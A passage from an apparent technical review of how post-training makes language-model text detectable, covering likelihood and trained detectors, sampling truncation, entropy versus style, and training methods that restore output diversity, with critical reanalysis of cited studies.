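| News articles | 11.7 / 7.8 / 5.3 | 55% / 25% / 12% |

The order is the same for all five kinds of text, with the post-trained models furthest from the corpus. The human figures are inflated because the corpus includes several of the collections the human texts came from, so some human continuations match their own copies in the corpus. The difference is smallest for opinion pieces, where the corpus covers the source less well.

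This problem doesn't affect the comparison between base and post-trained models in the same way, but memorisation might affect it. A base model that sees the start of a real news article may recite some of the rest, and a detector would be right to call the recited words human. But recitation can't be the main reason that base text passes as human. Only 13% of the base models' words in essays and 8% in opinion pieces fell within matching runs of ten or more words, yet Pangram classified over 90% of the base continuations as human across all five kinds of text.

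### Human, or only unfamiliar?

Anand and colleagues ran seven detectors, and all but Fast-DetectGPT, a likelihood detector, flagged post-trained text more often than base text. They attributed this exception to unreliability, because Fast-DetectGPT also flagged more human text than other detectors did. Unreliability doesn't fully explain the exception, because Fast-DetectGPT was 87.5% accurate in the test with post-trained and human texts, while Binoculars, another likelihood detector, was 81.5% accurate and still flagged post-trained text more often than base text.

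An accuracy of 81.5% means that Binoculars flagged post-trained text 63 percentage points more often than human text. Its accuracy ranged from 97.5% for Mistral to 59.4% for Olmo 3, where the difference was only 19 points. Anand and colleagues used a threshold of 0.85 instead of the 0.901 mentioned earlier, so Binoculars flagged fewer texts of every kind.

Both detectors use the same two Falcon models and make similar corrections, so the threshold is a likely reason for their different results. A detector with a loose threshold may flag most machine text from either source, along with much human text, and show no gap even if the underlying scores differ. Reporting AUROC for each pair of sources would avoid this problem.

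Fast-DetectGPT's result is also consistent with that of its predecessor, DetectGPT, which reached a high AUROC on news articles generated by base models. However, DetectGPT scored each article with the same model that generated it, an advantage detectors rarely have in practice.

DivEye doesn't need access to the model that wrote the text, but it does need labelled examples. Basani and Chen trained one DivEye detector on 75% of the data from eight model variants with different training. It recognised base text with 97.33% accuracy, and text from the DPO and "thinking" variants with 100%. An accuracy of 97.33% would be four errors in 150 texts, or two in 75, so the difference between the variants may be only a few texts.

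In another test, DivEye detected 98.8% of texts by GPT-2 XL, a base model, when it used GPT-2 XL to compute the surprisal values. The prompts were requests written for assistants, which a base model often answers badly, so these texts may have been easier to detect than good continuations of a news article.

No detector could tell base text from human text better than chance if the two had the same distribution. If a detector flags 97% of base texts and 10% of human texts, for example, the limit described in the previous section implies that the total variation distance between the two sources is at least 0.87.

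Pangram and GPTZero flag little base-model text, probably because they were trained on little of it. Chatbots write most of the machine text that schools and publishers worry about, so developers have good reason to train their classifiers mainly on chatbot text. A classifier trained this way labels text without a chatbot's habits as human, even if that text differs from human writing in ways the classifier never learned to use.

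This is an inference, because DivEye's accuracy and the commercial detectors' flag rates were measured on different texts. A trained detector can also pick up incidental differences between collections, such as length or subject. Training a commercial detector on base text and then repeating the matched-opening test would test this directly.

### A study that found no significant change in style

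*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) appears to contradict these results. Mahapatra counted 24 features of style, including semicolons, bullet points, headers and phrases such as "delve into", and didn't run any detectors. Each model wrote 1,000 texts in response to 15 essay prompts. Mahapatra divided each feature's frequency by its frequency in a large text corpus, so a ratio of 1 means the feature is as common in the model's texts as in the corpus. The table gives the average of the 24 ratios for each model.

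| Pair | Base | Post-trained | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 8.1 | 104.6 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.0 | 10.9 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 | 10.6 | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.9 | 7.0 | 0.46 |

Since none of the differences is statistically significant, Mahapatra concludes that post-training doesn't cause or worsen the typical "AI voice". But a p-value of 0.26 only means that a difference this large could easily arise by chance under the test's assumptions. The test has very little power to detect differences if even a thirteenfold increase isn't significant.

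The headers are probably the main reason. Post-trained OLMo used them about 2,097 times as often as the corpus, and this feature alone contributes 87 of the 104.6 in the table. Mahapatra doesn't name the test, but a t-test across the 24 features would give this kind of result. Suppose one feature's ratio rises by D and the others don't change. The average change is D/24, and its standard error is also D/24, so the t-statistic is 1 and the p-value is about 0.33, however large D is.

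The ratio of 2,097 also depends heavily on the comparison corpus. The corpus sample for OLMo contains only about 13 headers in roughly 30 million tokens, so a model reaches this ratio by writing about one header per thousand tokens. The Pile, which Mahapatra used for the Llama and Mistral models, has about 800 times as many headers per token. Measured against the Pile, OLMo's ratio would be about 2.6.

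In the only pair where the average fell, one feature also accounts for most of the base model's average. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B used "delve into" 178 times as often as the corpus, which contributes 7.4 to its average of 12.4. The Mistral models aren't a true pair, because the base model is version 0.3 and the post-trained model is version 0.2.

The average rose in three of the four pairs, and the geometric mean of the four changes is almost a threefold increase. Four pairs are too few to establish a general rule, since even increases in all four would give a p-value of 0.125 in a sign test. But Mahapatra had 1,000 texts from each model, enough to test each feature separately within a pair, which would have been far more sensitive. Even a convincing null result wouldn't contradict the detection results, because a classifier can use patterns outside these 24 features.

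### Preference tuning on its own

None of these studies isolates preference tuning. Anand and colleagues compare base models with post-trained ones and say they can't attribute the difference to any particular part of post-training. Mahapatra describes the two Llama pairs as isolating the effect of RLHF, but the models in each pair also differ by everything else Meta did after pretraining. DivEye's results for a DPO variant don't isolate DPO's effect relative to base text either, because DPO normally follows supervised fine-tuning.

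Xu and Zubiaga (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability*, test each stage of training separately. On two tasks, they compared Llama-7B, an early base model from Meta, with a version after SFT and another after SFT and RLHF. For question answering, they trained the models on questions and answers from Stack Exchange, many of which contain code. For instruction following, they used existing models whose reward model had learned from preferences simulated by other language models. The table gives the AUROC for each stage.

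| Task and detector | Base | After SFT | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following, Fast-DetectGPT | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Instruction following, GPTZero | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Question answering, Fast-DetectGPT | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Question answering, GPTZero | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

Preference tuning, the last step from SFT to RLHF, raised AUROC by 0.11 for both detectors on instruction following, but lowered it by 0.05 and 0.10 on question answering. Each AUROC comes from 100 machine texts and 100 human texts, so a value near 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.03. The fall of 0.05 could easily be chance. The rises of 0.11 and the fall of 0.10 are less likely to be, and they go in opposite directions.

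Xu and Zubiaga nevertheless conclude that RLHF makes text more detectable, because the answers become longer and more repetitive. For a question about what soil suits a cactus, the base model's answer was six words long, the SFT model's was 35 and the RLHF model's was 85. Length could plausibly explain the instruction-following results, since both detectors generally did better on longer answers and GPTZero doesn't accept texts of fewer than 150 characters.

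The evidence for repetition is weaker. The share of distinct n-grams fell from 0.42 in the base model to 0.24 after SFT and 0.18 after RLHF, but this score tends to fall as texts get longer. The average embedding similarity between answers hardly changed, rising from 0.06 to 0.09 after SFT and falling to 0.07 after RLHF, so preference tuning didn't make the answers more alike in meaning.

The human texts for instruction following are expert answers to biomedical questions, while the models answered general requests, so the detectors may partly have been distinguishing subjects rather than human from model writing. The comparison used the same human texts for all three models, which makes the rise across stages more trustworthy than any single AUROC. But a longer answer also gives a detector more chance to pick up the difference in subject, so differences in answer length could still affect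 the comparison.

Anand and colleagues matched the lengths of the continuations, so length can't explain the gap they found. Differences in length may explain much of the rise that Xu and Zubiaga attribute to RLHF, because they didn't control for it. To find out what preference tuning adds, researchers would need to compare one model before and after that stage, using the same length limits and human texts on the same subjects.

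## Is it low entropy that gives the text away?

Text from a post-trained model could stand out because the model chooses the most likely words more often than people do, which concentrates its probability on fewer words and lowers entropy. It could also stand out because the model prefers words, phrases and layouts that people rarely choose, a difference in style that doesn't have to change entropy. Concentration accounts for much of what likelihood detectors pick up. Trained classifiers such as Pangram seem to rely more on style, though the two effects are hard to separate.

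### Entropy and divergence

The KL divergence of a model's distribution q from the distribution p of human text depends on both:

KL(q‖p) = cross-entropy of q under p − entropy of q

The cross-entropy is the average surprisal of the model's text under p. The divergence is the cross-entropy minus the entropy of the model's text, so lower entropy increases the divergence only if the cross-entropy falls by less than the entropy does.

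Suppose people choose among three words with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The table compares them with three models. All results are in nats.

| Distribution | Entropy | Cross-entropy under p | KL from p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Sharpened: 0.9, 0.07, 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Reordered: 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 | 0.80 | 1.97 | 1.17 |
| Sharpened and reordered: 0.03, 0.07, 0.9 | 0.39 | 2.20 | 1.81 |

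Sharpening halves the entropy, but it also makes the text more predictable under p, so the divergence is only 0.12. Swapping the first and last probabilities leaves the entropy unchanged but produces a divergence ten times as large. The last model has the same entropy as the sharpened one, but it concentrates its probability on the word people use least, and its divergence is about 15 times that of the sharpened model.

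If people's favourite word has a probability of 0.7, even a model that always chose it, and so had zero entropy, would have a divergence of only −ln 0.7, or 0.36 nats. The limit is higher where people's choices are more varied. If their favourite word has a probability of 0.1, always choosing it gives a divergence of 2.3 nats.

A detector with access to both distributions could add up log(q/p) over the tokens of a text. If the tokens were independent, it would need about 40 tokens from the sharpened model to reach average odds of 100 to 1, and about four from the reordered one. Likelihood detectors don't have access to q. They flag text with low surprisal, so a detector whose scoring model matched p would catch the sharpened model but rate text from the other two as more human than human writing.

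### Comparing a post-trained model with its base

Some detectors try to measure what post-training changed by scoring a text with both a post-trained model and its base model. Wu and colleagues derive this score in two steps. They treat supervised fine-tuning as a reweighting of the base model's text by a hidden quality V, which covers things like format and following instructions:

P_SFT(x) = P_base(x) × exp(V(x)) / Z₁

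Preference tuning then aims at the KL-regularised optimum described earlier, with the SFT model as its reference:

P_post(x) = P_SFT(x) × exp(R(x)/β) / Z₂

Here R is the reward, and Z₁ and Z₂ make the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and adding the two equations gives

log P_post(x) − log P_base(x) = R(x)/β + V(x) − C

where C is log Z₁ + log Z₂. The left side needs only the two models' probabilities, so a detector can calculate it without the reward model or the training data.

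The derivation doesn't show that the score detects anything. For any two models that give every text a nonzero probability, we can choose V and R so that these equations hold, even if the training had rewarded spelling mistakes. We need experiments to find out whether the score works. Wu and colleagues used a pair of Llama 2 models to detect text from GPT-4, Gemini and Claude, which can work only if different developers' post-training changes text in similar ways.

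The subtraction removes much of the effect of difficult content. Suppose post-training raises the probability of a technical term from 0.001 to 0.0012 and that of an easy word from 0.6 to 0.72. Their log-likelihoods differ by more than six nats under either model, but both words became 1.2 times as likely, so each contributes 0.18 to the score.

It doesn't separate style from concentration, however. Suppose post-training did nothing except raise each next-token distribution p to a power γ above 1 and renormalise it. The score for a token would then be

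(γ − 1) × (log p(token) + H_γ)

where H_γ, the Rényi entropy, is a relative of ordinary entropy and also measures how uncertain the base model is at that position. Fast-DetectGPT adds ordinary entropy to the log-likelihood, so the two detectors would measure nearly the same thing. A high AUROC for the ratio is therefore compatible with pure concentration. It would be better evidence of a change in style if the ratio consistently beat Fast-DetectGPT when both used the same models.

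### The guarantees and the results

Wu and colleagues prove that, for long texts, a standardised version of the ratio clears at least as many human texts as Fast-DetectGPT does at the same rate of missed machine texts. The proof needs these assumptions, along with some technical conditions on the variances:

- The base model finds human and machine text equally likely on average.
- The post-trained model finds machine text more likely than human text, by at least some fixed amount per token.
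- In machine text, the ratio varies no more than the post-trained model's log-likelihood does.

Under these assumptions, subtracting the base model's log-likelihood leaves the average gap between human and machine text intact and doesn't add noise, so detection can't get worse.

The assumption that human and machine text are equally likely on average under the base model is doubtful. Text from a sharpened distribution is usually more predictable under the base model too, as in the three-word example. In Wu and colleagues' own tests, the base model's likelihood alone had an AUROC of 0.70 on news, 0.89 on stories and 0.82 on scientific abstracts, which would be surprising if the assumption held. When machine text is more likely under the base model, subtracting that model's score discards useful evidence.

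In practice, the subtraction still helped on all three kinds of text. The ratio's AUROC was 0.97 on news, 0.93 on stories and 0.98 on abstracts. Used alone, the post-trained and base models' likelihoods did about equally well, so the gain came from comparing the two.

The paper's full detector, LAPD, weights each token's ratio by the token's surprisal under the post-trained model, then standardises the total much as Fast-DetectGPT does. A token with a probability of 0.99 has a weight of 0.01, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a weight of 4.6. Most of the score therefore comes from tokens to which the post-trained model gives a low probability.

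The table gives AUROC on five benchmark sets when every detector used the same Llama 2 pair.

| Benchmark | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars | Ratio | LAPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M4 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| DetectRL, by generator | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| DetectRL, by domain | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| RAID | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| RealDet | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Average | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

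The plain ratio does much better than Fast-DetectGPT on one set and much worse on another, so these results don't show whether the ratio measures more than concentration. LAPD has the best average. Wu and colleagues' headline result is that it closes 46% of the gap between the strongest rival and a perfect score, but the rivals in that comparison used Falcon models. When every method uses the same Llama 2 pair, LAPD closes 26% of the gap.

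The ratio also needs base and post-trained models from the same family. When the families differed, its average AUROC fell to between 0.56 and 0.77, because differences in pretraining then affect the score.

### Does machine text earn a higher reward?

If post-training pushes text toward high rewards, a reward model might detect machine text without comparing probabilities. *ReMoDetect* (Lee, Tack and Shin, 2024) tested this with a small reward model from the open project OpenAssistant. The model usually scored GPT-4's stories higher than human ones, with an AUROC of 0.93. On the same stories, plain log-likelihood reached 0.86 and Fast-DetectGPT reached 0.96.

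The result was weaker on news and biomedical texts. The unmodified reward model averaged 0.79 across stories, news and biomedical texts, which implies an average of about 0.72 without the stories. Lee and colleagues suggest that post-training covers common kinds of text more thoroughly than expert writing.

To build their detector, they trained the reward model further to score ChatGPT's answers above human answers to the same questions, with human answers partly rephrased by a language model scoring in between. A penalty kept the model's scores on its original training data from changing too much. The extra training raised the average AUROC on GPT-4 text from 0.79 to 0.98. But the resulting detector is a classifier trained on labelled machine text, so the higher figure is weak evidence of which text ordinary reward models score higher.

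The finished detector also recognised text from a version of OLMo that had been through SFT but no preference tuning, with AUROCs of 0.94 to 0.99. Lee and colleagues reply that the example responses used in SFT also reflect human preferences. That is plausible, but it means this kind of detector can't show which training stage made the text detectable.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model*, obtain a reward score from the ratio instead. As in DPO, they rearrange the formula for the optimum to get the reward, which is β times the log-ratio of the two models plus a term that depends on the prompt. A detector usually doesn't have the prompt, so they use an empty one for every text. The extra term is then the same for every text and doesn't affect the ranking, so their detector, IRM, is the same plain ratio that Wu and colleagues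 use. But preference tuning rewards answers to actual requests, so the ratio may not measure that reward when there is no request.

They tested it on DetectRL, with text from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2, Claude Instant and Llama 2 70B.

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| IRM, Llama 3.2 1B pair | 0.97 |
| Binoculars, Llama 3.2 1B pair | 0.92 |
| ReMoDetect | 0.90 |
| IRM, Gemma 2 2B pair | 0.87 |
| Log-likelihood, post-trained Llama 3.2 1B | 0.80 |
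| IRM, Qwen2.5 1.5B pair | 0.75 |
| ReMoDetect's reward model before further training | 0.70 |
| GRM-gemma2-2B, a general reward model | 0.51 |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B, a general reward model | 0.46 |

The paper's overall average covers more tasks and mixes AUROC with another accuracy measure. On that average, IRM scored 91.8 with the Llama pair, compared with 87.7 for Binoculars, 85.9 for ReMoDetect and 77.5 for log-likelihood. With the Gemma pair, IRM scored 77.1, slightly below Binoculars' 77.8 with the same models. With the Qwen2.5 pair, IRM scored 69.7.

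The two general reward models performed close to chance, although Liu and colleagues chose them because they predict people's preferences well. So not every reward model scores machine text higher. One reason may be that reward models are trained to compare replies to a request, while DetectRL consists of abstracts, news, stories and reviews. In *ReMoDetect*, three other reward models scored machine text higher, but only on stories.

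The ratio's performance also depends on the model pair, which is a problem for the idea of a common imprint. On the same test, the Qwen2 1.5B pair reached an AUROC of 0.90, well above the pair from its successor, Qwen2.5. Perhaps newer base models were trained on so much chatbot text that post-training changes them less, but Liu and colleagues didn't test this.

### Changing the sampling but not the model

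Sampling settings allow a more direct test of concentration. They change how often the model chooses unlikely tokens without changing its weights, so its ranking of the possible next tokens in a given context stays the same.

*The Truncation Blind Spot* (Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people choose words that common truncation rules would exclude. The researchers ran human-written fiction, Wikipedia articles and news through five open models. The median rank of the human token in the model's predictions was 1 or 2, but the mean was between 50 and 155, because people mostly write a word ranked at or near the top and occasionally one ranked very low. Depending on the rule, truncation would have excluded 8% to 18% of human tokens, and a disproportionate share of those were content words.

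Small exclusions add up over a passage. If each human token had an independent 8% chance of falling outside the limit, only about one in 4,200 human passages of 100 tokens would contain no such token. A detector with access to the model and the rule could establish with certainty that none of the others came from that model under that rule. This is an idealised case, because real exclusions aren't independent and detectors rarely have access to the settings.

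Garcés Arias and colleagues also trained classifiers on just two features of a text, its average log-likelihood and variety of n-grams. The mean AUROC across 1.8 million machine texts was about 0.97. In an earlier version of the paper, they attributed most of the variation in detectability to truncation settings and found only a weak relationship with model size or architecture. The settings that made text hard to detect often made it incoherent too.

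*DMAP* tested DetectGPT, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars on text generated with and without truncation by three models that it treats as base models, using a different model for scoring. With truncation, the AUROC was above 0.5 in 26 of 27 combinations of detector, model and dataset. Without it, all 27 values were between 0.20 and 0.49. For example, Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC on news generated by Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.70 to 0.20.

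The formula for KL divergence helps explain this reversal. When one model scores another's text, the average surprisal equals the writing model's entropy plus its divergence from the scoring model. A base model sampled from its full distribution has high entropy, and the scoring model was trained to predict human text rather than the base model's, so the base model's text can look more surprising than human writing. An AUROC of 0.20 means that the detector's scores still separate the two kinds of text, but in the opposite direction from the one intended.

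*DMAP* also found that a popular software library had truncation on by default when researchers ran the original tests of these detectors, so text they described as fully sampled often came from truncated sampling. DetectGPT's average AUROC of 0.97 on news written by base models is probably partly due to this. Without truncation, the paper finds a much weaker effect than earlier work reported, even when the same model writes and scores the text.

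Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025), in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, varied the sampling more widely. They generated text from one model, Llama 3.2 3B, with 37 combinations of sampling method and setting. Binoculars' AUROC ranged from above 0.99 to below 0.01. Across the combinations, it correlated at −0.91 with the average entropy of the scoring model's predictions, and Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC correlated at −0.94. The total variation distance between the original and altered next-token distributions had almost no correlation with either detector's performance. Likelihood detectors evidently respond to how predictable a text is, not to how far sampling has shifted the next-token distribution.

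The lowest AUROCs came from settings that often produced nonsense. Values near zero again mean that the scores separate the texts almost perfectly, but in the wrong direction. Dubois and colleagues note that a second threshold, for unusually surprising text, would fix this for Binoculars. Fast-DetectGPT had a more serious problem, because its scores for human and machine text overlapped almost completely for some settings.

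These experiments show that concentration is enough for likelihood detectors to identify text, and that machine text without it can evade them. They don't establish that post-training has the same effect as truncation. *DMAP* gives some evidence on this. With a very small scoring model, text from ChatGPT and the post-trained version of Mistral 7B leaned toward likely tokens, while text from the Mistral base model leaned toward unlikely ones.

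To look for the cause, the paper fine-tuned small Pythia models on the same requests with three different sets of responses. Only responses that Llama 3.1 8B wrote at a temperature below 1 made the models' text lean toward likely tokens. Human responses didn't, and neither did Llama's responses at temperature 1. This fits the earlier result that SFT tends to copy the entropy of its data. Part of the concentration in a post-trained model may therefore come from the sampling settings used to generate its training examples.

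### Evidence for a difference in style

Pangram's detector makes no explicit use of likelihood, according to the company behind it. *Seeing in Pangram Space* (Masrour, Thai and Emi, 2026) describes the detector as a language model fine-tuned to classify documents. Its inputs don't include perplexity, "burstiness" (how much surprisal varies through a text) or any other hand-made feature.

They trained a simple linear model on the classifier's internal activations to test what information it contains at different layers. Using activations from the second layer, the linear model distinguished human from machine documents with 83% accuracy, and by layer 24 it made no mistakes. The test set was only 100 documents, so the 83% is approximate. The high accuracy at such an early layer suggests that detection depends heavily on vocabulary. Masrour and colleagues point out that even simple models that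 ignore word order often work adequately as detectors.

A linear classifier could also use the activations to identify which of six model families, each from a different company, had written a document. It was up to 91% accurate, although Pangram's training data for this version didn't label the family. If machine text differed from human text only in being more predictable, it would be hard to tell six families apart this well. But Pangram doesn't seem to need this information to detect machine text. An earlier version, 3.2, separated the families less clearly than version 3.1 but was better at telling human from machine text.

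Pangram may still use predictability, even though it has no perplexity feature. Its underlying network is a language model, so it may well represent how expected each word is, and fine-tuning could make use of that.

Results from Dubois and colleagues' trained classifier also suggest that low entropy isn't the only thing that gives the text away. When the classifier was trained on a mixture of all the sampling settings, its accuracy was about 95% or higher on every setting, including those that produced vocabulary about as varied as in the human texts. Some of this accuracy came from quirks of the human examples, though. Accuracy fell to 72% when the researchers replaced the human test texts with news articles from another source.

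Finally, Anand and colleagues found that one direction in a model's internal activations carries much of what Pangram detects in seven of the 11 post-trained models they tested, a smaller part in one and little in three. In three of the four models they checked with Fast-DetectGPT, it carries little of what that detector detects. We would expect this difference between the detectors if the direction mostly represents style. But the direction isn't purely stylistic, because it also affects fluency and relevance, and the results for the other models suggest that no single direction explains the whole effect of post-training.

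### How far each explanation reaches

Concentration explains when likelihood detectors work and when they fail. They work when post-training or truncation makes text more predictable, and their scores reverse when a base model samples from its full distribution. A change in style affects their scores only if it also changes how predictable the text is, and they can miss even a large change if it makes the text more surprising.

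Concentration is a less convincing explanation for Pangram. In the matched-opening test, Pangram flagged nearly all the post-trained continuations but few of the base ones. Both kinds of model used the same sampling settings, with mild truncation, so truncation can't have caused the gap. Concentration from post-training itself still could have, because post-training usually lowers entropy as well as changing style. The information about model families and the weak link with Fast-DetectGPT make style the more likely explanation, but this evidence is indirect.

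Often the two explanations describe the same change. If a model opens half its essays with a phrase that people use once in a thousand essays, its openings become both less varied and less like human ones. The last model in the three-word example is a similar case, since its entropy is low but most of the divergence comes from which word it prefers.

A better test would compare base and post-trained continuations of the same openings, matched for average entropy per token. If Pangram still flagged far more of the post-trained ones, low entropy couldn't be the reason. If the gap mostly disappeared, low entropy would explain more of Pangram's success than the current evidence suggests.

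## Can distinguishability be used to check what training did to a model?

If a classifier can distinguish a model's answers from those of an earlier checkpoint, training has changed the answers. That alone doesn't show whether they became narrower, more accurate or more harmful. The classifier is still useful as part of a wider check because it can detect changes that don't alter entropy.

### A check to run after each stage

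No study has tested the following check as a whole, but most of its parts come from work described in earlier sections. A developer would run it after supervised fine-tuning, again after preference tuning and again after reinforcement learning. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) notes that studies of creative writing usually compare a base model with one finished model, which can't show what each stage contributed.

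1. Fix a few hundred prompts and keep them out of training. Include questions with one right answer, open-ended requests, contested questions and harmful requests, and report each group separately.
2. Sample about 50 answers to each prompt from the earlier and the later checkpoint, at temperature 1 without truncation. Use the same prompt format and length limit where possible.
3. Collect human answers to the open-ended prompts, from many different people.
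4. Measure the branching factor and semantic diversity of both checkpoints, and their calibration error on the questions with known answers.
5. Train a classifier to separate the two checkpoints' answers on half of the prompts, and compute its AUROC on the other half.

*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, by Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), provides a template for the classifier. They fine-tuned a text-embedding model on about 10,000 outputs from each source, and it distinguished the base version of Qwen2.5-7B from the post-trained version with 96.8% accuracy. In their main experiments, base models continued web pages while post-trained models answered chat requests. If they did the same in the Qwen comparison, part of that accuracy comes from the difference in prompts.

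Their classifier was much worse at telling sampling settings apart. When one model produced both sets of answers with different sampling methods, accuracy was between 50% and 60%. When the classifier had to distinguish five temperatures from 0 to 1, accuracy was 38%, compared with 20% for guessing. Temperature changes entropy a lot, so this kind of classifier evidently responds more to a shift in what the model writes than to a narrower range of outputs.

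A classifier trained to tell two checkpoints apart can miss a loss of diversity, partly because it is given only one answer at a time. Suppose that for each prompt, the earlier checkpoint gives each of four ideas equally often, and the later one always gives the same one of the four. If that idea varies unpredictably between prompts, a classifier given one answer to a new prompt has an AUROC of 0.5, even though the effective number of ideas per prompt has fallen from four to one. A classifier given two answers to the same prompt can check whether they match. They always match for the later checkpoint and match a quarter of the time for the earlier one, which gives an AUROC of 0.88.

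The table is this reference's own synthesis. Its last column suggests what to investigate and isn't a diagnosis.

| Branching factor | Semantic diversity | Calibration error | AUROC, later against earlier | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Same | About 0.5 | No change that these prompts bring out |
| Lower | Same | Same | High | More uniform wording or format, with as many ideas as before |
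| Lower | Lower | Same or lower | High | Fewer errors or fewer good answers; compare correct answers only |
| Lower | Lower | Higher | High | Narrowing, with confidence rising faster than accuracy |
| Same or lower | Lower | Same | About 0.5 | Narrowing onto a different favourite for each prompt |
| Same | Same | Same | High | A change in style or content, harmless or not; read the answers |

Comparing the later checkpoint's answers with the earlier one's shows what training changed. Human answers are needed to measure how far the later checkpoint is from people. Suppose people choose among three words with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and training moves a model from 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 to exactly the human distribution. A classifier could then distinguish the later checkpoint from the earlier one but not from people. Human answers also show how much variety a prompt allows. A base model's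 answers aren't a reliable guide to this because some of their variety is nonsense.

### Why scores for single answers miss collapse

A typical benchmark grades one answer per prompt and averages the grades, so the average doesn't change if a model replaces 50 different good answers with one good answer. In *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026) asked a post-trained Qwen3-4B ten times to invent a monster for a game set underground. Every answer described nearly the same translucent child spirit, but a grader who saw only one of them would have no reason to object.

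The same thing can happen after release. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (2026) describes a system whose accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 while its outputs became repetitive. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, reports that diversity fell by a factor of 6.5 and uses the case as an example of a failure in which every measurement in use looks normal. A measure of diversity would have shown the problem.

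### Training methods that try to keep variety

Samuel and colleagues also developed a training method, ReDiPO, to bring back some of the lost variety. For each prompt, they sample 16 answers from the base model and 16 from the post-trained model, which then rewrites the base model's answers in its own style. After removing unsafe and poor answers, they pair up answers that a reward model scores about equally. In each pair, the preferred answer is the one less similar to its closest neighbour among the other answers. They then run ordinary DPO on the pairs.

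The table shows how the post-trained model's results changed after ReDiPO. The number of distinct answers comes from NoveltyBench. On MT-Bench, a language model grades conversational answers from 1 to 10. IFEval tests whether the model follows precise instructions, and the last column gives the share of harmful requests in HarmBench that the model fulfilled.

| Model | Distinct answers out of 10 | MT-Bench | IFEval | Harmful requests fulfilled |
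|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.6 → 6.0 | 7.45 → 7.04 | 82% → 81% | 4% → 3% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 5.6 → 7.4 | 6.92 → 6.96 | 82% → 84% | 10% → 8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.2 → 7.4 | 6.48 → 6.59 | 74% → 68% | 23% → 19% |

ReDiPO closed 55% to 72% of the gap in distinct answers between the post-trained models and their base models. It seems to have reduced quality only slightly. The largest losses were 0.41 points on MT-Bench for Qwen and six percentage points on IFEval for Llama, both close to the margin of error in these single runs. The drops in harmful answers were also within that margin. Qwen's IFEval score hardly changed while the variety of its answers more than doubled, so a developer who looked only at that score couldn't have told the model before ReDiPO from the model after it.

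Another method, DDPO, gives more weight to preference pairs in which the preferred answer is unusual. When Samuel and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with each method on the same 5,500 prompts, the DDPO model gave 6.8 distinct answers and the ReDiPO model 5.9. But the DDPO model scored 5.29 on MT-Bench, against 7.38 for ReDiPO, and fulfilled 30% of harmful requests, against 7.5%. DDPO was designed for creative writing, so general chat benchmarks may be an unfavorable test of it. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) describes a similar trade-off. Its method trains a base model further on creative writing, then applies a weight change to restore instruction-following, and the size of that change has to be chosen so that the model keeps the added variety.

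A higher diversity score doesn't mean that every kind of variety has returned. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a paper at a workshop of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), examined the emotional arc of stories (how the mood rises and falls) and their type of opening, which measures of wording and embedding distance can miss. Both still narrowed in a model trained with techniques meant to preserve diversity. The paper's preliminary explanation is that training exploits and amplifies implicit signals in the preference data.

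This is a problem for the proposed check too, since its measure of semantic diversity will miss any feature that the embeddings represent poorly. For stories, a developer could have a language model label each story's opening, arc and setting, then calculate the effective number of different openings, arcs and settings. Changing how tokens are sampled probably won't make these features much more varied. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) predicts that token-level methods will do little for narrative variety, although it didn't test all of them.

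### Natural text and detectable text

If post-training makes text detectable, developers might treat a low detection rate as a sign of natural writing. Sai Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested in *PolyAlign* whether low detection rates and natural writing go together. They grouped human answers by language, type of conversation, type of response and length, and trained four small models to match the answers in each group. One of their methods, Bucket-SFT, is supervised fine-tuning that weights every group equally. Another, HDPO, adds a penalty to DPO for answers whose features fall outside the usual human range.

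The table gives their English results. People rated the naturalness of answers from all four models on a scale of 1 to 5. The detection rates are averages over the same four models, calculated from the paper's figures.

| Training | Naturalness | Flagged by Binoculars | Flagged by Fast-DetectGPT | Flagged by RADAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.80 | 49% | 30% | 99% |
| Ordinary SFT | 4.50 | 35% | 16% | 91% |
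| DPO | 3.10 | 55% | 32% | 97% |
| Bucket-SFT | 4.75 | 36% | 14% | 92% |
| HDPO | 4.85 | 46% | 24% | 96% |

HDPO text had the highest naturalness rating, but all three detectors flagged it more often than text from either kind of SFT. In Chinese, RADAR flagged DPO text less often than text from the untrained models (48% against 63%), although people rated the DPO text less natural (2.95 against 3.80). Sai Teja and colleagues conclude that low detectability is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for natural text.

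That conclusion is sensible, but this is a weak test of it. What the paper calls naturalness is the raters' score for response quality. Many of the human answers in the data are only a few words long, which is too short for detectors to judge well. The paper also gives no detection rates for the human answers, so we can't tell how much of RADAR's 91% to 99% detection rate reflects a tendency to flag everything. The disagreement between detectors is easier to trust. One detector flagged about a quarter of the answers and another flagged nearly all of the same answers, so a single detector's rate would be a poor target for training.

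### False alarms

The check can raise an alarm over a change that is an improvement. Three cases are likely to come up often.

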